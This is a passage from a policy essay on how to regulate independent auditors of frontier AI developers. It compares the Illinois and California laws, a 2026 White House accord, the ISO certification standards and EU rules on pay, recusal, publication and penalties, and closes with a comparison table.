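The Act doesn't provide for a factual-accuracy review either. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. These terms are better than those of many voluntary audits. But the developer publishes the summary, which is the part most people will read, and the auditor has no right to correct it.

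Under the Digital Services Act, regulators get the complete report. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general can demand access to the report, but only "subject to the redactions" that Illinois's Act permits. The Illinois Act's exemption from public-records law mentions unredacted reports in officials' possession, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to provide one.

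Only the attorney general can sue for a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any covered developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. The penalties apply to the developer, and the Act creates no way to punish or disqualify a dishonest auditor. Its whistleblower protections cover the developer's staff but not the auditor's.

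The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, including with its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. The developer can also restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a finding the developer disputes.

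California has begun regulating auditors before requiring frontier audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two Californian laws of 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition is optimistic about the Californian bills, but it is an advocacy group that testified for them.

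The first version of AB 1405, from February 2025, barred auditors from having a financial interest in the company they audited, beyond what the audit itself required, and from taking a job there within 12 months of finishing the audit. The job ban shows what a register can add, because a private contract could rarely impose such a ban in California. But the bill defined an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so it was unclear whether the ban covered a firm's individual testers.

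That version also gave the public a website for reporting misconduct by auditors, and protected auditors' employees who reported it. But it required the auditor to give its report only to the audited company, and in most cases the auditor needed written permission to disclose anything confidential, so a developer could have suppressed an unfavorable audit without breaking any of those rules.

### The White House accord

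The most prominent American commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that is not a law. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that companies should have under the accord: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

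Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it states that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They have until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, to put in place minimum internal standards for the safety controls that the auditors will assess. An auditor may therefore sign a contract before anyone knows what it will measure the company against, which gives the company a chance to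 negotiate the scope later.

The main criticism is that the accord doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't establish who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In one of her examples, a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then writes a favourable report on them could still call itself independent under the accord. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins and to undergo independent quality reviews.

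Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Suppose a thorough audit costs $500,000 and a superficial one costs $100,000. If both satisfy the accord, a developer that only wants to keep its promise will buy the superficial one, and thorough auditors will lose business.

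Desai's and Sullivan's criticism is sound, although their companies both sell AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured established firms. The two-page accord had no room for a full code of ethics, but it could have included a sentence banning result-based pay, as the Illinois law does. Its only safeguard against suppression is that auditors report to the board committee, which is part of the company.

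If a company misses a deadline, the government can complain and the press can report it. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit might face a case under ordinary consumer-protection law, but the case would be hard to win while "independent" has no agreed meaning. The accord also could not substitute for the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only one that requires independent audits on equivalent or stricter terms.

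### Certification standards

Certification bodies are companies that check whether an organisation's management meets a published standard. They can certify a developer's AI management under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the conduct of bodies that certify any kind of management system, and in July 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for AI.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. It does not explicitly ban contingent fees, but certifiers must show that financial pressure doesn't compromise their decisions. They may not offer consultancy on management systems. Staff who have advised a client must normally stay off its audit for two years, and all staff must report possible conflicts. The people who decide whether to grant a certificate must be different from those who did the audit, so an auditor who favors the client does not make the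 final decision.

The standard also sensibly lets the client object to the auditors' conclusion but not rewrite it. At a closing meeting, the auditors present their findings to the client, and the two sides try to resolve disagreements. The auditors must record any that remain and refer them to the certification body. The client normally receives a confidential report, however, and the public sees only the certificate.

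An accreditation body checks certifiers against these standards and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. Certifiers can still sell certificates without accreditation, though careful buyers may not accept them. A certificate covers the developer's management procedures, not the model itself, so a developer can be certified for well-documented risk assessment procedures and still release a dangerous system.

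### When the auditor uses the developer's own model

All these instruments define independence by personal and financial ties. Auditors now often use AI models to read transcripts or grade answers, and an auditor with no ties to OpenAI might use one OpenAI model to judge another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that related models tend to miss the same faults, so such an audit lacks a kind of independence that the professional codes do not cover.

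Adding more models of the same family helps little. If the errors of *n* AI auditors have correlation ρ, the auditors provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade every audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence, and take the lowest of the three as the overall grade. In their model, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is only an illustration, because it depends on assumptions they chose, including that 90% of the misses by an AI auditor from the same family have a shared cause. A lawmaker could deal with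 much of the problem by requiring auditors to disclose which models they used and to have people, or another developer's model, repeat the important checks.

### How to supervise auditors

Supervision can raise both q, the chance of exposure, and L, the auditor's loss if exposed. In the earlier example, a false report earned the auditor $200,000 but carried a 5% chance of losing $2 million. Suppose an inspector rechecks one audit in five and detects half of the false reports among them. The chance of exposure rises to about 14.5% and the expected loss to $290,000, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly. If there were no inspections but exposure also meant losing a licence worth $3 million, the expected loss would be $250,000.

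Accreditation tests whether an auditor has the skills and procedures to do the work. It can be repeated and doesn't need a new government agency. But accreditation bodies usually charge the auditors they accredit, so they have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the developers they audit. The EU reduces this problem by requiring national accreditation bodies to be non-profit and allowing only one per country, so auditors have little chance to shop around.

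Licensing makes it illegal to work without approval, and the state can take the licence away. Loss of recognition is milder, because a disqualified auditor may still publish reports, but those reports no longer satisfy a legal duty. This would suit Illinois, since the state could refuse to count audits by a firm that had accepted a contingent fee, without having to regulate everyone who tests AI.

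Neither power achieves much if nobody reads the audits, as Gujarat's experience with licensed pollution auditors showed. Inspection fills that gap. The PCAOB, for example, selects finished audits of American public companies and examines the files. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, it found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these auditors were licensed and knew they might be inspected, so AI auditors, who know they won't be, are unlikely to do better.

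Liability lets people who relied on a bad audit sue the auditor. American courts have been reluctant to allow negligence claims from people who had no contract with the auditor, partly because a single report can reach an unlimited number of readers. A small nonprofit auditor could not pay much in damages anyway. Legislators could require auditors to carry insurance, as the AI Act does for most notified bodies, but insurers might charge too much or refuse to cover catastrophic risks.

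An easier way to increase personal responsibility is to make the lead auditor sign the report, as Illinois does. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, which found that audit quality improved and fees rose after British financial auditors had to start signing reports in their own names. Other changes at the time may explain part of the improvement.

A voluntary code such as AEF-1 lacks all these powers. Evaluators assess themselves against its checklist, no inspector reviews their files, and an evaluator that breaks the conditions can keep working. Its members could expel an offender, but they would be judging a colleague in a very small field. Bak-Coleman's criticisms mostly concern gaps in the standard's wording. Closing every gap would give readers better grounds for complaint, but there would still be nobody with the power to act on their complaints.

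Weak supervision can be worse than none if it gives official approval to poor audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a developer facing a lawsuit could point to its clean audit as proof that it took reasonable care.

### Would strict rules shut out small auditors?

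Heavy regulation could exclude the small nonprofits and academics who do much of the best work. If accreditation, insurance and record-keeping cost $400,000 a year, they would take up a fifth of a $2 million nonprofit's budget but a negligible share of a global accounting firm's. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act, and they could end up doing most frontier AI audits too. These firms often sell other services to developers, so strict rules could shift the work to auditors with more conflicts of interest.

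The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected to mandatory audits in its letter on AB 1405. It said that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and enough resources. The lack of a framework for professional conduct is an argument for regulating auditors, as the bill proposed.

Other requirements cost auditors more than the conflict-of-interest rules do. A nonprofit can promise to refuse contingent fees and publish its contract terms for almost nothing. Exempting small auditors from these rules would be a mistake, because small auditors are the most likely to depend on one client. Recusal is a burden for a team of three, but the team can borrow a reviewer from another group.

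Lawmakers can scale the expensive parts of oversight to an auditor's size. Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects other firms at least every three years. The original AB 1405 capped registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. It applied its main duties only to audits that a state law required, so a university group that tested a public chatbot for a research paper would not have had to register.

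California's enacted ban on unregistered audits sounds broader. If the state reads "audit" to include any outside test of a model, the ban could silence researchers no developer hired, who are less exposed to developers' influence. The state should require registration only when a developer or employer uses a report to meet a legal duty or advertises it as an independent audit. METR could then publish research without registering, but would have to register before signing an Illinois compliance audit.

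### The instruments compared

The table shows how each instrument treats the three rules. The row for California's register gives the terms of the 2025 bill as introduced.

| Instrument | Pay | Recusal | Corrections and publication | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Bans contingent fees; limits related services for 12 months before and after | No individual rule; declaration of interests | No right to correct; bans undue influence; regulators get the full report | Fine on the platform |
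| AI Act, notified bodies | No express ban | Bars staff involved in developing or selling high-risk AI | Appeal against the decision | Fine on the auditor, or loss of designation |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | No detailed rule | No detailed rule | Evaluators control publication, subject to confidentiality | Fine on the developer if it breaks the Act |
| Experts appointed by the Commission | The Commission appoints them | Must be independent of all AI providers | Developer can respond before a measure | The Commission can replace the expert |
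| Local Law 144 | Bans financial interests; contingent fees not mentioned | Bars auditors who work for the employer or vendor | Employer publishes a summary | Penalty on the employer |
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Bans contingent fees and financial interests | Disclosure only | No rule on drafts; limited redactions with reasons | Penalty on the developer |
| California's register | Bans most financial interests | No job with the client for 12 months | Report goes to the client | Public can report misconduct to the state |
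| White House accord | None | None | Report goes to a board committee | No legal penalty |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | No express ban; certifier must manage financial pressure | Usually two years after advising the client | Auditor records unresolved objections; report usually confidential | Loss of accreditation |
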